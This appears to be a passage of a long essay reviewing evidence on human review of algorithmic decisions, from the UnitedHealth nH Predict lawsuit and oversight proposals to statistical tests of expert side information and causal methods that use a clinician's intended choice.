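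The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* explains that the 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that a later reviewer reversed, so it does not measure the model's error rate. On the complaint's numbers, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the rest could be much lower. This is a form of the selective labels problem. A reversal also counts against the whole process, including any doctor who signed the refusal, not just the software.

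In a court filing, UnitedHealth Group (2026) describes an arrangement that looks stricter than many oversight laws require. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. Cases that might end in refusal go to one of about 122 physicians, who have had eight to twelve weeks of training and must review each patient's information individually. As described, the arrangement does not allow software to refuse care. To judge whether the physicians' review was real, we would need to know how long they spent on each case and how often they rejected a proposed refusal, especially when nH Predict's output supported refusing care.

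No court has yet decided that question. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the patients could sue over whether those people had made them. UnitedHealth could have broken that promise even if a program made excellent decisions.

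In March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of the relevant evidence in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026). The company must produce documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, on the pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care, and on its internal AI Review Board. It does not have to produce the source code or data. The judge expressly left open, for now, whether the program makes coverage decisions.

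She also cited a 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted the reviewing company and its software together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it. By September 2026, the court had not certified the suit as a class action, and UnitedHealth was still denying nearly all of the allegations. Patients of another insurer make similar claims about the same tool in *Barrows v. Humana, Inc.* (2024).

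### Proof before deployment

Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers and leave the software in charge. He wants agencies to show that a system deserves to be used, and that people can oversee it, before they switch it on. He calls this institutional oversight, and it would work roughly as follows:

1. The agency asks whether the use is acceptable at all. Green would ban some, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate the software became.
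2. It then considers how much individual judgement the decision needs and how far tests support the software. Where a fixed rule is enough and the software has passed rigorous tests, it may decide mostly or entirely alone. Where the decision needs judgement and the software is unreliable, people decide without it.
3. For anything in between, the agency must run experiments on people and software together, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. If the combination doesn't improve decisions, the agency leaves the software out.
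4. It publishes the results, and an elected body or the public must approve the system before it starts. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve new surveillance technology in this way.
5. After that, the agency keeps records of overrides and checks them, for instance for racial disparities.

This puts responsibility on the leaders who choose the system, and makes it harder for them to blame a clerk later. Crootof and colleagues likewise want regulators to govern the person and the machine as one system, drawing on what engineers have learned about how people work with equipment. A rule could cover the reviewer's caseload, what her screen shows, and her power to say no.

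Tests with planted errors would need to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%. They may also be more alert because they know it is a test. Public approval suits a city better than a private insurer, which answers to shareholders and regulators instead of voters.

Appeals remain necessary because no test finds every mistake, but Green thinks they are a weak substitute for the earlier steps. Many people don't know that they can appeal or can't afford to, and by the time they win, the harm may already be done. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes the case of Carol Clemens, a plaintiff in the UnitedHealth suit. She allegedly went home because she couldn't afford her nursing facility, fell three days later and was soon in hospital with a brain bleed. Winning an appeal later could have refunded her costs but not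 prevented the fall.

### Can better review be built?

Defenders of human review reply that most of this evidence comes from people in badly designed jobs. They argue that many of the failures should shrink if reviewers have training, time, authority and a better screen. Green accepts that some improvement is likely. So far, the measured improvement varies with the remedy.

The usual suggestion for improving a reviewer's screen is to add explanations of the model's advice, but the results have been disappointing. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians which part of an X-ray had influenced the model, and this did not significantly protect them from the biased advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think first, for example by having them choose an answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment with 199 participants, these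 designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

General training seems to do little on its own to help reviewers catch errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and check its output. Those who received sound advice from a chatbot scored 84.9% on a set of diagnoses, while those whose advice contained planted errors in half the cases scored 73.3%. The trial included no untrained doctors, so we can't tell whether they would have done worse. Practice at catching errors looks more promising. In follow-up experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching in which targets were common, with feedback after each image,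 helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again.

This supports one of the remedies in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, which is to plant errors in a reviewer's queue and give her a break or more training when she misses them. Mitchell and her co-authors would also rotate reviewers between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They concede that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use it against the reviewers it was meant to help.

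More time should help a reviewer who has something to check. Rastogi and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had longer to decide were less likely to follow an AI's wrong suggestions.

The most encouraging case comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. They see a risk score as advice and can depart from it. For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family and the authority to act on it.

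Authority probably works best when employers reward people for using it well. In another flight simulator study in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable for either. If naviHealth did require staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, as STAT's reporting suggests, it was making them accountable for agreeing with the software.

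## Whether people know things the system does not

The Allegheny County staff knew things about families that their software didn't, but that won't be true of every job. Zhang and Bareinboim proved that a system never does worse by receiving a person's intended choice, but their theorem doesn't identify the jobs in which people know things the system doesn't. An organisation can test whether its own staff do.

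### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Comparing people's accuracy with the system's can mislead about whether people know things the system does not. People may be more accurate only because the system is badly built, in which case a better program using the same records would match them. They may also be less accurate than the system and still know something it lacks, like the physician in the invented clinic.

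Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to show how an expert can be both worse and better informed. Suppose the outcome is

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

where *X* is on file and only the expert can see *U*. A good algorithm predicts *X*. The expert looks at both numbers but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and her prediction also contains some noise of its own. Because she throws away so much detail about *X*, the algorithm can be far more accurate than she is, yet her prediction still contains a clue about *U*. A colleague who ignored *U* altogether would also lose to the algorithm, and his employer could drop him without losing any information. Their accuracy scores alone wouldn't show which of the two to keep.

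### Pairing cases and swapping predictions

Alur and colleagues test whether the expert has any signal at all. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to knock down, is

*Y* ⟂ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *Ŷ* is the expert's prediction and ⟂ means "is independent of". In words, once we know what is on file, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The test works like this:

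1. Find pairs of cases whose files are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the expert's errors across all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction she made for the other.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole shuffle many times.
5. See how often the shuffled predictions do better than the real ones, settling ties at random. If they rarely do, reject the null hypothesis.

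Suppose two patients have identical files. The physician admits one and sends the other home, and only the one she admitted turns out to need urgent treatment. Swapping her two correct decisions would make both wrong. If she had admitted both patients, or if both had had the same outcome, a swap would not change her number of errors. Therefore, only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ are informative.

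Suppose she got nine of ten such pairs the right way round. If she knew nothing beyond the file, she would be equally likely to get each pair right or wrong. She would then get nine or more right only about 1% of the time, so she probably knows something that isn't in the file.

The test is less reliable when the files in a pair match only roughly, because a physician who merely reads files carefully might then seem to have private knowledge. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

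α + [1 − (1 − ε)^*L*] + 1/(*K* + 1)

Here α is the analyst's target error rate, *L* is the number of pairs, *K* is the number of shuffles, and ε measures how far the worst-matched pair departs from a fair coin toss. If the files in each pair are identical, ε is zero and the middle term disappears. With 1,000 pairs and an ε of 0.001, the middle term is 0.63, so the guarantee is very weak. More pairs make it easier to detect real knowledge, but the analyst has to accept worse matches to get them.

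### Bleeding patients in the emergency room

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 people who came to one of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. An emergency physician had to decide whether to admit each of them. Hospitals often base this decision on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines consider patients who score 0 or 1 safe to send home.

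Patients counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days. About 42% met that definition.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients needing admission who got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

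If accuracy were the only criterion, the hospital should replace its physicians with the last rule, which would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed a bed. The cautious rule based on the guidelines is also more accurate than the physicians, but it misses slightly more of these patients than they do.

In the swap test, however, swapping the decisions between patients who matched on all nine facts added errors in 42 of 1,000 pairs and removed them in two. Chance alone would produce such a lopsided result less than once in a thousand tries. The physicians were therefore telling apart patients whom no algorithm could distinguish using only those nine facts.

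This is strong evidence that the physicians knew something extra, but it doesn't mean they knew a lot. Swapping made no difference in the other 956 pairs, partly because the physicians admitted nearly everyone.

What the physicians knew also matters. They may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, but a physician can ask. In many hospitals, though, the patient's list of medicines is already on the computer, so a system that read the whole record might have this information too. The test can only show that people know something the analyst left out of *X*.

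It also assumes that the expert's decision doesn't affect the outcome. This is doubtful here, because a patient already in a hospital bed may be more likely to have an urgent procedure, which would make the decision to admit him look like foresight. Alur and colleagues reply that a separate specialist usually decided on procedures, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. This reduces the problem but doesn't quite remove it.

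A negative result would have been hard to interpret. With only 100 pairs, swapping added errors in five of them and removed errors in one, which isn't quite enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% threshold. A hospital that stopped at 100 pairs might have concluded that its physicians knew nothing the system didn't. The researchers warn against treating their test as a recommendation to automate.

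### Cases that look the same to the algorithms

Identical files are often scarce. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of the bleeding patients by the same nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. When the files are X-rays, no two are identical.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore relax the requirement. They group cases that differ on file but that algorithms can't usefully tell apart. The analyst first chooses a class of models, which might be a few existing programs or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group of cases is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in that class,

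|Cov(*f*(*X*), *Y*)| ≤ α

within the group. Cov is the covariance, which is close to zero when two quantities don't tend to rise and fall together, and α is now a small tolerance. Inside such a group, none of the models' predictions has much to do with who turns out to be ill. The analyst then checks whether the expert's judgement does.

If it does, a simple formula that uses her judgement within the group will have an average squared error at least 4 Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α lower than that of any model in the class. For example, suppose half the patients in a group are ill and no model in the class can distinguish them from the healthy ones, so α is zero. A doctor who is right about 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones has a covariance of 0.10 with the outcome. Using her opinion cuts the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.21.

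This method can't always distinguish private knowledge from skill. The doctor may have seen something that isn't on file, or she may have used the information in the file in a way that none of the chosen models can. The difference matters to an employer because a better model could replace her skill but not information that only she has.

The main medical example compares the skill of three radiologists with that of eight leading algorithms from a public competition at spotting atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did about equally well. But in 148 cases (29.6%), all eight algorithms classified the patient as having the condition, and the radiologists could identify some of the patients who didn't.

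So people had something to add in nearly 30% of cases, but the benefit was smaller than that sounds. In this group, the published percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without it. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed the condition in 17 of the 106, so she got 107 cases right. The algorithms classified everyone in the group as having the condition and got 106 right.

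Her opinion did contain information, since 79% of the patients had the condition when she said yes and 49% did when she said no. But if false alarms and missed cases are equally bad, this information is barely enough to change any decision. Her opinion would be more useful to a hospital that particularly wanted to avoid false alarms.

The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no side information in the strict sense. A radiologist who had met the patient might have done better. The answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of five other radiologists, so habits that radiologists share could have been mistaken for knowledge.

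When the researchers returned to the bleeding patients, the same method gave mixed results. They allowed any decision tree up to three levels deep and ended up with seven groups. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, but adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362 among 724 patients held back for testing. That difference could easily be due to chance.

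For each of seven patient groups, a hospital could admit everyone, discharge everyone or ask the physician, which makes 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Under one policy, the hospital consults physicians about a single group and automates 86% of decisions. This cuts needless admissions considerably, but the hospital admits only 97.4% of the patients who need a bed, and guidelines call for at least 99%. Under another policy, it admits 99.7% of them, the same share as the physicians do, but automates only 7.6% of decisions, all about very high-risk patients whom the physicians admitted anyway.

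### Knowing what will happen and knowing what to do

A college adviser's knowledge is much harder to detect than a radiologist's. A radiologist's opinion has no effect on whether the lung in the picture has collapsed, but an adviser who tells a student to drop a course is trying to change how well the student does. Her actions could therefore be correlated with good results for several reasons.

Suppose that, among students with identical files, advisers recommend a special timetable to half. Of those students, 80% do well, compared with 60% of the others. Here are two explanations:

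- The advisers gave the timetable to students with a health problem that isn't on file. Only 30% of these students would have done well without it. The other students would have had the same results either way.
- The advisers gave the timetable to unusually keen students, 80% of whom would have done well anyway. It made no difference.

The records would be the same in both cases. They would also be the same if the timetable did harm and 95% of the students who received it would have done well without it.

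Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, define what an adviser must do to count as an expert in this sense. Let *u* be a circumstance that isn't on file, and let Δ(*u*) be the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), the difference the action makes, among students who share the same file and that circumstance. An action is "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

- **It works.** The action helps this kind of student, so Δ(*u*) is above zero.
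- **The adviser aims it.** The circumstance makes her more likely to take the action.
- **The aim matters.** The action helps students with the circumstance more than it helps students without it.

In the timetable example, the advisers who spotted the health problem meet all three conditions, while those who picked keen students meet only the second. Schechtman and colleagues prove that no analysis of the files, actions and outcomes alone can establish expert targeting. An analyst can still check whether actions and outcomes are related among students with the same file. If the targeting is expert, they will be, unless two effects happen to cancel exactly.

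In a randomised trial at Georgia State University, some students who entered in 2016 got more intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk. Their grades improved and more of them graduated, though Georgia State was the only one of eleven participating institutions with significant gains. The trial tested the whole programme, so it can't show how much the advisers' own knowledge contributed.

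The advisers had logged each meeting and ticked which of 20 listed interventions they used. The cleaned data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. The researchers paired students who had similar files and swapped the advisers' actions, much as Alur's team had swapped predictions. They looked for links between these actions and both good and bad outcomes, because advisers often step in when a student is in trouble.

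Five of the 20 types of intervention were linked to outcomes. Recommending a schedule and developing a degree plan were associated with better outcomes, while asking the student to book an appointment, correcting a schedule and warning about slow progress were associated with worse ones. These five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the data, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that 67% of interventions were *potentially* expertly targeted.

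That figure is best read as a generous upper estimate for these five types, because it counts every use of them, even those that needed no special knowledge. The statistical evidence for each type also only just passed the usual threshold. In addition, the pairing used facts from enrolment, such as school grades and test scores, but not the grades students had earned since. An adviser who reacted to last term's failed course would therefore seem to have private knowledge, even though the grade was already in the university's computer.

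The advisers' written notes are better evidence. One adviser arranged classes close together for a student whose health made long walks difficult. Another was planning for a student who had come to college mainly because a parent pressured them. Enrolment data probably could not have revealed either circumstance.

The notes also suggest why three interventions were associated with worse outcomes. Advisers were often responding to signs of trouble, so the interventions probably didn't cause the bad results. But many of those signs didn't depend much on advisers' private knowledge. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for asking a student to book an appointment, 109 were about low engagement. Most of these were about students who hadn't booked an appointment or had missed one, which an appointment calendar could show.

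Some of the good results also occur because students who ask for help with next term's schedule usually intend to come back, whatever the adviser recommends.

### What happens when systems can read and listen

Side information depends on what the system receives, and systems receive much more than they used to. In another of the 2024 experiments, Alur and colleagues used photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle. People guessed from the photo whether the group had succeeded, while the algorithm got only a list of 33 features, such as the number of people and their ages. The algorithm was right 72.2% of the time, against 67.3% for the best set of human guessers, but people's guesses still added information. Today a model could take the photo as input, which might remove some or all of people's advantage.

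Written notes are another source that earlier systems mostly ignored. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a text and extract only the facts that an existing recommendation missed. In one task, a vision model estimates from an X-ray whether a patient has heart trouble, and the language model searches the radiologist's report for findings that would improve that estimate. The language model's training reward is how much the extra findings raise the best achievable result. The value of the physician's advice in Zhang and Bareinboim's clinic was measured the same way.

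Guo and colleagues report that the extracted findings improved decisions by both people and language models in controlled studies. This could make it unnecessary for a second doctor to read the radiologist's report, but the radiologist would still be needed to write it. Before a hospital automates decisions that rely on its staff's notes, it should check who will write those notes after the change.

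Some expert knowledge is skill in weighing facts already on file, and experts may be unable to put that skill into words. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, report that language models can infer it from experts' behaviour. The resulting guidance improved decisions more than the experts' own explanations did, and narrowed the gap between novices and experts. If this holds in other jobs, tacit skill becomes a weaker reason to keep an expert on every case. The guidance wouldn't help with a fact that only the person in the room has noticed.

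*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examined how much people can add when they and a model have exactly the same material. It compared GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with over 420 people recruited online. The questions tested knowledge, fact-checking, understanding of long documents and the ability to spot deception. The model was right 68.9% of the time, versus 49.9% for the people's majority answer.

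The model was wrong and the people right on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing the right answer when either had it would have raised accuracy to nearly 78%. Choosing between their answers based on how confident each was gave 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 percentage points over the model alone. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to when to use the people's answer instead.

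Showing people the model's two most likely answers did little to help them catch its mistakes. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions.

The participants were not specialists and had no private information, so the results are not evidence about a nurse who has just spoken to the patient. They are a warning for any workplace where the reviewer has only the information the system has. Such a reviewer probably has even less to add when the model is stronger than GPT-5-mini.

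A system can also collect information by asking for it. A program that talks to patients could ask about blood thinners as easily as a physician could. Schechtman and colleagues doubt that this would work for everything, because people may reveal sensitive information only to someone they have a relationship with. They also point out that advisers' reasons were too varied to capture by adding a few more boxes to a form. Students may also have good reason not to want sensitive information in a database.

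I expect people's side information to shrink fastest in jobs where they mostly read documents or images, and slowest in jobs where they visit people, examine them or win their trust. This is a guess, and an employer doesn't need to rely on it.

### Settling it for one workplace

An organisation can run a simple version of the test on its own cases. It should give the system everything it would have in use, including notes and recordings. For a trial period, staff should write down what they would decide, and briefly why, before they see the system's output. Alur and colleagues note that *X* can be the system's own prediction, so instead of matching whole files, the analyst can group cases that received the same score and check whether the staff's choices still predict outcomes within each group.

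If they do, the reasons may show why. If most of the reasons are missed appointments or medicines already on record, the organisation can add those to the system's inputs and run the test again. Any advantage the staff still have is the best available estimate of how much they gain from information the system can't be given.

This requires many cases. In the hospital data, only 44 of 1,000 pairs could count as evidence for or against the physicians, and a workplace where people rarely treat similar cases differently would have even fewer such pairs. It also requires outcomes for both kinds of decision, so a lender would have to approve some loans that its staff would refuse.

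When a decision is meant to change the outcome, as in advising or treatment, the organisation also needs to leave some decisions to chance. The adviser would first record whether she recommends the special timetable, and a coin toss would then decide whether the student got it. If the timetable helps the students she recommended it for more than it helps similar students she passed over, she knows something about whom it helps. Using a coin toss is acceptable only when nobody has good reason to think that either option would harm the student.

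## Whether a system can learn from the choice a person would have made

Tossing a coin after the adviser has recorded her recommendation would show both whether she knows something and how well the timetable works for the students she recommends it to and for those she passes over. A system needs those figures before it can use her recommendation. Zhang and Bareinboim gave their clinic's system the corresponding figures from the start. A real hospital would have to find them, and neither its records nor an ordinary clinical trial contains them all.

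### What an ordinary trial loses

For each treatment *x* and each intended choice *i*, the system needs

E[*Y*(*x*) | *i*]

which is the average result of treatment *x* among patients for whom the physician intended *i*. At a low hormone level, the clinic has four of these averages:

| | Physician intends the drug | Physician intends no drug |
|---|---|---|
| Success if the patient gets the drug | 25% | 85% |
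| Success if the patient doesn't | 85% | 25% |

The clinic's records contain only the two 25% figures, because patients received whatever the physician intended. An ordinary randomised trial doesn't supply the other two, because chance picks the treatment and nobody records what the physician would have chosen. Each arm of the trial is an even mixture of patients from both columns, so 55% succeed with the drug and 55% without it. The researchers would rightly report that the drug makes no difference on average, and a bigger trial would only make the 55% estimates more precise.

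A program that learns by trial and error misses the same figures unless it receives the physician's intention. In their 2026 introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as part of a broader limit. They argue that the usual ways of learning a policy (studying old records, experimenting, and calculating effects from a causal model) don't cover everything a decision-maker could learn, however much data and computing power it has.

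### Recovering the missing figures by subtraction

When there are only two treatments, a trial and ordinary records are enough if the analyst combines them. The patients who get the drug in the trial are of two kinds: those whose physician would have prescribed it anyway and those whose physician would not. The trial's average is therefore a weighted average of the two groups. In the clinic, the records show that physicians prescribe the drug to half of these patients and that 25% of that half succeed. If *q* is the success rate of the drug in the other half, then

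0.55 = 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × *q*

and *q* is 0.85. The same sum for withholding the drug gives the other 85%. In general,

E[*Y*(*x*) | *i* ≠ *x*] = (E[*Y*(*x*)] − P(*i* = *x*) × E[*Y* | *i* = *x*]) / P(*i* ≠ *x*)

where P is the share of patients. The trial supplies the first term on the right and the records supply the rest.

*Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet, 2024) uses this formula to derive a shortcut for deciding whether the system should overrule a physician who wants to give the drug. The shortcut compares never giving the drug with always doing what the physician wants. These policies differ only for the patients she would treat, so if never giving the drug has the better average result, overruling her helps those patients on average. In the clinic, never giving the drug succeeds 55% of the time and following the physician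 succeeds 25%, so the system should overrule her when she wants to give it. For each recorded type of patient, a hospital can therefore work out the whole rule from the average results of treating everybody, treating nobody, and current practice.

The subtraction works only if the trial and the records cover the same kinds of patient, physicians sometimes choose each treatment for every recorded type of patient, and a treatment works equally well whether a physician chose it or it was assigned at random. Violations of the first assumption can be hard to spot. If the trial had recruited slightly healthier patients and found a success rate of 60%, the subtraction would give 95% instead of 85%, which still looks plausible. A trial rate of 70% would give 115%, which is impossible and would reveal the error. Small errors also grow when one choice is rare. If physicians withheld the drug from only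 5% of patients, an error of one percentage point in the trial's average would move the estimate for those patients by 20 points.

### Why a third treatment breaks the sum

Suppose the clinic has treatments A, B and C, and physicians intend each for a third of patients. In a trial A succeeds 50% of the time, and in the records it succeeds for 30% of the patients to whom physicians gave it. The patients who get A in the trial now include two groups whose results are unknown, those intended for B and those intended for C:

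0.50 = (0.30 + *q*_B + *q*_C) / 3

The analyst learns only that *q*_B and *q*_C add up to 1.20. Treatment A might succeed for 60% of each group, or for every patient in one group and 20% of the other. Recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because there would still be one equation with two unknowns. The data may therefore not determine whether the system should overrule a physician who intends B.

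*Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Shi and Qi, 2026) presents a method that handles any finite number of treatments without a new experiment. It uses proxies, which are recorded facts that reflect whatever the physician noticed. Missed appointments, for instance, might reflect poverty. The analyst has to assume that the proxies are good enough to stand in for the hidden factor, which is hard to check when nobody has measured that factor.

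### Asking first, then tossing the coin

Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl proposed a more direct remedy in *Bandits with unobserved confounders* (2015). A bandit, in this field, is a problem in which somebody chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Their experiment keeps the person's intention instead of erasing it. The 2026 introduction calls the method counterfactual randomisation, and in a hospital it would go like this:

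1. The physician examines the patient as usual and decides what to prescribe.
2. Just before she acts, somebody records her decision.
3. Chance picks the treatment, whatever she decided.
4. The hospital records how the patient does.
5. An analyst sorts the patients by intended and actual treatment and averages the results in each combination.
6. From then on, the system asks the physician what she intends and gives the treatment that did best for patients with that intention.

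With three treatments, this yields all nine averages without subtraction. It also solves the casino puzzle, where the machine a gambler leans towards pays out 15% of the time and the other pays out 45%. If gamblers lean towards each machine equally often, an ordinary trial would show both paying out 30% of the time, and the casino would look fair.

The hospital's old records still help. When the randomly assigned treatment matches the one the physician intended, the result should resemble those already on file, so the analyst starts with some data for these combinations of intended and assigned treatment.

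In *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate this method in an invented drug court. A judge sends each offender to either counselling or peer support, and the choice succeeds if the offender doesn't reoffend within three months. The judge's choices succeed for 75% of high-risk offenders but only 25% of low-risk ones. In an ordinary randomised trial, counselling succeeds for 60% of each group.

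| Who decides | Success |
|---|---|
| The judge | 35% |
| The better treatment in the trial, for everyone | 60% |
| The judge for high-risk offenders, the trial's better treatment for the rest | 63% |
| A system that uses the judge's intended choice | 75% |

The best rule follows the judge's decisions on high-risk offenders and reverses them on low-risk ones. Giving each decision-maker the cases it handles better, as in the third row, discards the judge's opinion of low-risk offenders, which is useful because it is so often wrong.

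Recording the judge's choice mattered most here, and the causal method is less necessary than the table might suggest. Because there are only two treatments, subtraction would have produced the same rule from the trial and the judge's record. Raghavan and Bareinboim also ran a learning program that treated the judge's choice as one more fact about the offender, and it needed about 200 more cases to settle on its choices.

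### Which what-ifs an experiment can answer

Researchers generally assumed that no experiment could directly answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, which form the top level of Pearl's hierarchy. The 2015 method was an exception, and Raghavan and Bareinboim work out how many others there are. They start from the physical limit that a case can go through any given process only once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it, and withholding it next month would test someone whose body has changed.

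From this they derive a criterion. Assume that the experimenter can control what each process receives as separately as the causal structure permits. An experiment can then collect a set of facts about the same case unless those facts, or anything that leads to them, require one variable to take its value under two different conditions. Two questions about the imaginary clinic with treatments A and B fall on opposite sides of this line:

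- **How would A have worked for the patients to whom the physician was about to give B?** This needs her intention and the result of A. Each happens once, so an experiment can record both.
- **Of the patients who received B and stayed ill, how many would have recovered on A?** This needs the results of both treatments in the same patient, which no experiment can collect.

A quantity like the one in the first question is called realizable if somebody could physically gather data on it. It is identified if an analyst can compute it from data of some other kind. With three treatments, the averages the system needs are realizable but not identified from a trial and ordinary records, so a hospital that wants them has to run the new experiment.

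Raghavan and Bareinboim's algorithm takes a causal diagram and a list of what the experimenter can do, and either produces the required sample or reports that no one can. They prove that it finds a suitable experiment whenever one exists. The algorithm depends on the diagram and the list being right, and people in a hospital may disagree about both.

The algorithm can also find clues other than the intended choice. In the other simulation, a woman wants to limit her time on a social network, which she suspects of exploiting her habits. Each evening she feels like using either her phone or her computer. She keeps to her limit on 65% of evenings if she follows her inclination, 70% if she picks a device at random, and 75% if she uses her inclination as a clue. This rises to 80% if, before choosing a device, she also logs in briefly to see which advertisements appear.

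Every extra clue multiplies the combinations to test. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) use the causal diagram to discard options that duplicate others or can't be best before any are tested. They require the experimenter to state which interventions are possible, because a hypothetical intervention can be well defined mathematically but impossible to carry out.

### Superoptimal regimes

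Medical statisticians came to intended choices through their long-standing work on how a treatment affects the kind of people who would choose it, which can differ from its effect on everyone else. They call a policy a regime, and the optimal regime is the best rule that uses only the patient's file. Stensrud and colleagues call the best rule that uses both the file and the doctor's intended choice "superoptimal". It does at least as well on average as either the optimal regime or the doctor, by the same reasoning as in Zhang and Bareinboim's theorem.

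Stensrud and colleagues use the example of a doctor deciding whether to move a patient to intensive care. The hospital asks her whether she would transfer the patient if the choice were hers, and uses her answer as data alongside the patient's file. The rule assumes that her answer matches what she would have done. They present it as help for a doctor who keeps the final say. For each type of patient, it shows her when overriding the recommendation based on the file alone improves results on average, and when she should follow that recommendation whatever she thinks.

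Modern patient preference trials already use the design that counterfactual randomisation needs, although they record the preferences of patients instead of doctors. Patients say which treatment they would like, and the trial then randomly assigns them to the treatment, to the alternative, or to whichever they asked for.

Stensrud and colleagues point out that if asking the doctor improves results, the hospital can try to find out what she is responding to and start recording it.

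How much does a person have to notice before it is worth asking? For a choice between treating and not treating, Wang and colleagues give an exact condition. Asking beats the best file-based rule only if, for some type of patient, the treatment helps one group and harms the other, where the groups are the patients the person would treat and those she wouldn't. They also provide a small invented example, with one fact on file and one that only the person can see. Their formulas give these average scores, on a scale where a decision-maker who knew both facts would score 1:

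| How often the person's choice matches the hidden fact | Person alone | Best rule from the file | Best rule using her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

At 70%, her choice reveals quite a lot about the hidden fact, but not enough to change any decision, so asking her gains nothing. The threshold would differ in another example. Still, a hospital that has shown that its doctors know something extra, as Alur and colleagues did, can't assume that a system will do better by asking them.

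A patient's intention can be useful too, not just a professional's. Wang and colleagues suggest deep brain stimulation as an example, in which an implant stimulates part of the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. A patient may switch the implant on and off according to how she feels. She may choose the timing badly, but her choice reflects feelings that no sensor detects, and a device that also reads her brain activity could use both sources of information.

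Even without a trial, records can be used to narrow the possible results of a rule that stays close to current practice. Suppose doctors treat half their patients and each patient's outcome is either a success or a failure. If a system followed the doctor in 95% of cases, chosen at random, and did the opposite in the rest, only the outcomes of those 5% would be in doubt, so its possible success rates would span at most five percentage points. If it instead treated a random half of patients regardless of the doctor's choice, it would treat the same share as doctors do but depart from their choices half the time, so the range could be ten times as wide. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (Levis, Kennedy and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. As a rule tied to the doctor's own choices approaches what doctors already do, the bounds on its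 results shrink to a point, which generally doesn't happen for a rule that matches only the share of patients treated.

### One decision after another

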